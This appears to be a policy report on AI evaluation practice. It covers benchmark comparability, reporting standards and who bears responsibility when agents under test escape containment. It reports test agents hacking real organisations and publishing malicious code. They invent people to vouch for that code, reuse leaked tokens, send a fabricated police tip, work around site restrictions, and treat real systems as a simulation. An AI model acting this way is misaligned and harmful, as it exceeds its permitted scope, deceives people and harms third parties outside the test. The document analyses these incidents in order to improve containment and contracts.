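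The American centre has separately reached similar conclusions. NIST AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* introduces, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all possible questions of that kind. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy have to allow for luck in the choice of questions. Results from contractors with different tasks can be compared only on generalized accuracy, and only if both sets of tasks sample the same kind of work. North's and South's tasks might both be labelled "data repair" but sample different kinds of work.

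NIST's analysis of 22 models also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two problem sets, but their results on individual questions varied more from attempt to attempt on one set than on the other. When results for each question are fairly consistent, a contractor gains more from adding tasks than from repeating them. Repeating tasks becomes more useful when results vary more between attempts.

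### Attempts at a common procedure

Statistical methods cannot adjust for unrecorded settings, so several public bodies have published non-binding guidance on what evaluators should record and report.

NIST issued AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmark tests, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The last three practices in the draft concern reporting. Practice 3.1 is to quantify uncertainty through statistical analysis. Practice 3.2 is to share details and data. Here NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as the total, and it lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 is to qualify claims suitably. Results by item are the most valuable of these to a buyer with several suppliers, who needs them to pair the anchors or fit a hierarchical model.

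Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft focuses too much on average success. Its researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. An owner can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not around one that fails unpredictably, even if both have the same average. The researchers ask for at least a measure of how much results vary between runs of each task, and for tests with reworded instructions and simulated faults. This would also help with comparisons, because if rewording a task changes an agent's score a lot, two contractors who wrote their own instructions should expect different results.

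In February 2026, after workshops in San Diego, the Network published its first joint list of key practices its members agreed on and questions that remained open (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). The list was a step towards guidance and imposed no reporting duties. A fuller document for third-party evaluators came out in July, after a meeting in Seoul.

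That document asks evaluators for much more detail, including the model's version and host, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the sampling settings and the level of reasoning effort. They should state whether the model's safeguards were on and describe any attempts to bypass them. They should also report the rule for combining repeated attempts, a measure of uncertainty, and any signs that the model recognised the test, and keep full logs of the tested model and any judge model. The Network left agents out of the document's scope, so an institute commissioning agent tests has to add the scaffold, the tools and the sandbox to the list itself.

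The Network's advice on tuning causes a problem for small suites. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items to improve the setup and only 20–30% for the final score, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. With 50 tasks, that split leaves 10 to 15 for the final score, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 13 to 16 percentage points. A contractor with 50 tasks would do better to tune on a separate public set and keep all 50 for the result. The Network also leaves open the two questions a small supplier most needs answered: whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and what an evaluator with little money should do first.

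Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gives a shorter list in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, its method, the system's configuration, and the uncertainty and limitations of the results. It also asks them to withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. An institute can apply this last point to the public version of a report and still require the full data for itself.

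The simplest way to get those data is to require a file with one row per attempt. Each row would list the task and its version, the model and its host, the scaffold, the budget, the attempt number, the grader and the result, plus a reason if the supplier left the attempt out of the total. Fifty tasks with ten attempts each would need 500 rows, which the testing software can produce automatically. With such a file, the institute could have seen at once why Model A scored 57.1% in one country and 59.53% in another.

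Having one body run every test would avoid most of this work. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation works this way, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program is starting with only a few models and tasks, and that NIST warns against reading too much into the early results.

### The case for different methods

Agreement between institutes is reassuring only if their tests don't share the same errors. In the joint test, the instructions for one Intercode puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. If every institute runs the puzzle from the same files, this mistake will lower all their scores, and the scores will still match.

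Suppose five institutes use the same method, which overstates ability by 10 points, and each result also has a random error of 5 points. Averaging the five results cuts the random error to about 2 points but leaves the 10-point bias, so the combined figure looks precise but is wrong. If the institutes used different methods, with unrelated biases of about 10 points each in either direction, averaging would cut the bias to about 4.5 points. Readers would also see from the wide spread of results that something was wrong.

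In the joint test, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. Both judge models classified the request as innocent, and only the human annotators recognised it as malicious, so using a second judge model did not catch the error on this task. Kenya's team called disagreement between evaluators "especially instructive" because it tended to reveal tasks where the user's intention was ambiguous or where a tool's limits made it hard to tell a safe result from a failed one.

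Different uses may also need different tests. A hospital and a power company, for example, have little reason to want the same suite. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, notes that requirements and methods vary significantly between fields and offers organisations a way to assemble their own assessments.

Unplanned differences, though, are mostly useless, because nobody can trace them to a cause. The institutes could learn from the disagreement over Model B's ordinary requests only because Japan and Australia had marked the same outputs. If each had run its own agent on its own tasks, the 28% and 12% figures would not have been comparable.

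An institute could get most of the benefit of both approaches by giving every supplier the same 50 anchor tasks, plain scaffold and row-per-attempt format, then letting each supplier use its own tasks, agent and grader for the rest of the contract. If two suppliers agree on the anchor tasks but differ widely on their own tests, the plain setup works the same way in both places and the difference comes from what the suppliers added. The institute should then have each supplier try the other's method on a few tasks before deciding which result to believe.

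## Who is responsible when an agent under test acts outside its limits?

An institute that sends its tasks to a supplier relies on the supplier to keep the agent away from other people's computers. In July 2026, several AI developers learned that agents had broken into real systems during tests in an environment built by Irregular, which has also supplied AISI. The same month, agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against outsiders.

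UK AISI's sandboxing protocol separately considers which tools a model can use, whether it can break out of the computer hosting it, and what it can reach over the network. An agent that can't escape its host may still have internet access. Some testers provide access deliberately because a real attacker would have it, and others leave it open by mistake. AISI's rule against tasks that encourage real-world harm covers neither case, since an agent with internet access can do harm that no task author encouraged.

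### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026).

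Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how the models compare, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public (OpenAI, 2026). Testers can't reset the internet between runs as they can a sandbox, so open access can distort the measurement as well as endanger outsiders.

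The network was set up as AISI intended, but the task prompt was misconfigured. In a number of runs, the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could only solve the task by going out of scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but it gave no rules for using the open internet.

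AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, and told OpenAI on 3 August. AISI is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also plans an independent review by METR.

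AISI ran the test, opened the internet connection and disabled the filters, so there is little doubt that it was responsible. It acknowledges that it accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

### One supplier and four developers

Responsibility is harder to assign in the Irregular case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 past runs searched, Claude reached the internet while working in or with Irregular's test environment and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

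In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. In another run, Claude published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

The prompt would have been correct for a sealed environment, but apparently nobody checked that the environment was sealed. A program that tried to open an outside website from inside the sandbox could have found the fault in seconds. Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute, because a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six runs.

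Irregular attributes incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google to the same fault. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had told the developers in late July and that they disclosed the incidents separately, Google last. In August, before Google's disclosure, The Record asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, and the firm declined to answer (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Another client therefore could not have learned from public statements whether its own tests were affected. In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said the firm had fixed the fault in a day, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

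Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By September, it had also found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. So Irregular was responsible for the environment, and Anthropic for the prompt, for not checking its supplier's work, and for how it had trained the model. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good rule for engineers, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the three organisations.

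### Harmless-looking tests on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping.

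In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Claude sent it on 18 July and Anthropic found it on 28 September, a delay the police department called "unacceptable". The review that Anthropic began in July had not included this evaluation because it covered only cybersecurity tests.

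Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic's new detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case when it tested them, but this is only modest evidence that they will stop new cases, because Anthropic already knew what the reported ones looked like.

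### The ten practices

A week later, CAISSI published guidance on such incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices, and The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them all. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it does not divide the work between a task author, an evaluation operator and a commissioning body. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from who can carry out each step.

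| Practice | Main steps | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents the least access they need, state the limits of the task, build a way to stop runs | Operator, with the author stating the limits |
| 2. Readiness | Hold drills, score severity, use outside auditors, have senior leaders accept the risk | Operator, with the commissioner also accepting the risk |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, scaffold, host computer and network | Operator, with the author describing the intended route |
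| 4. Secure monitors | Try to defeat the monitors, keep agents away from the logs | Operator |
| 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, environments and model weights | Operator, with the developer keeping the weights |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke credentials | Operator, on its own initiative or the commissioner's order |
| 7. Recovery | Check that the new controls would have caught the incident, then restart | Operator, with the author repairing the task and the commissioner approving the restart |
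| 8. Affected parties | Tell those whose systems the agent compromised, share timelines and transcripts | Operator, or the commissioner if the operator fails to |
| 9. Government | Make any reports the law requires, then voluntary ones to CAISSI and the NSA | Operator and commissioner |
| 10. The public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate | Commissioner and operator |

The operator does most of the work, because it can see the network traffic and cut the connection. The engineer who wrote the library task can't monitor an institute's computers, but can state that the task needs no internet access, so the operator knows that any outside connection is a fault. A task writer can also contribute to an incident by writing a misleading prompt, as happened in AISI's case.

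The commissioner's main job is to decide whether a risk is worth taking. The agencies want a run to start only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and they allow one risk assessment to cover several runs. An institute that asks a supplier to open the internet and disable safeguards has created much of the risk, so its own leaders should approve that decision.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. It treats an action as instructed even if a hostile outsider planted the instruction. A contract using this definition might not require a supplier to report that a malicious web page had hijacked its agent. A safer contract would require a report whenever an agent contacts a system outside the test's scope, whatever the cause.

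*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices are for laboratories and neglect the outsiders that agents harm. This is a little unfair, because practice 8 covers notifying outsiders, including organisations that were not the agent's final target. But the guidance is voluntary, so it gives them no right to be notified. According to the column, OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened.

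NIST plans more guidance on incidents. Participants at a NIST workshop on the subject said responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### What a contract should settle

After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that a buyer should also be able to find out months later whether its runs used a faulty configuration. None of these documents provides contract wording. The middle column below gives published recommendations or plans, and the right-hand column gives inferences from the incidents.

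| Matter | In published documents | Inferred contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | A strict list of permitted addresses where possible, and a monitored gateway (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Access stays closed unless the commissioner approves it in writing, and the operator tests the closure before each batch of runs |
| Monitoring | Real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions (AISI) | A named person is on duty while agents run, and the commissioner can read the logs |
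| Authority to stop | Agreed stop conditions (OpenAI) and automatic shutdown (The National Law Review) | Operator, commissioner and developer can each stop a run, and the supplier is still paid |
| Notification | Notice to affected parties and any legally required reports (The National Law Review) | The supplier tells the commissioner within 24 hours, and tells every other client that used the same environment |
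| Liability | Advice to review indemnity clauses (The National Law Review) | The supplier pays if it failed to close a connection, and the commissioner if it asked for an open one |

Payment for stopped runs matters because a supplier paid only for completed runs has a reason to let a doubtful one continue. The time pressure Lahav described would strengthen that incentive. To notify other clients, a supplier needs a record of the configuration used in each run. This could be included in the file that lists each attempt in its own row, which also helps an institute compare results.

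Liability is the least settled of these matters, and The Record reported in August that significant questions about it remained unanswered. If a £600,000 contract limits the supplier's liability to the contract price, and an outside company recovers £2 million from the institute for the supplier's error, the institute can reclaim only £600,000 from the supplier. Removing the limit might not help much, because specialist firms are small. Irregular has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, and a freelance task author has even less to pay with. Commissioners will probably have to require insurance or bear part of the risk themselves. Liability would become a more pressing problem if Britain made testing a legal duty, because developers could no longer refuse a test whose containment they distrusted.

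### Realism and containment

Bloomberg reported that AISI and Lahav both argue that controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. Without it, a low score may be falsely reassuring. But Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets.

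Tests often need much less than full internet access. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, which a list of approved sites, like the one in CAISI's cyber tests, could allow. Operators would need to choose the sites carefully, because many that supply software also let anyone publish it. The open-source project in AISI's case was on one such site, and Claude published its malicious code on another. An operator could let agents download but not upload, or keep copies of the tools on a local server.

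Even a sealed environment would not be perfectly safe. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by escaping theirs through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with packages, according to SC Media. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often.

A test without internet access can still reveal a lot. The Astra models succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range without it, and having it could hardly have made that result more alarming. Access is more informative when an agent fails, because the agent may have lacked something a real attacker would have. A commissioner could start every test offline, read the transcripts of failed runs, and allow specific sites only where they show such a gap. Far fewer runs would then put outsiders at risk.

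A more realistic simulation also makes it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the test. Before Mythos 5 published its malicious code, it reasoned that doing so would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Test designers can easily prevent some of these mistakes by giving fictional companies addresses that internet standards reserve and nobody can register, such as those ending in ".example". This would make a range easier to recognise as a test, but an agent that got out would not find a real company's website at the same address.
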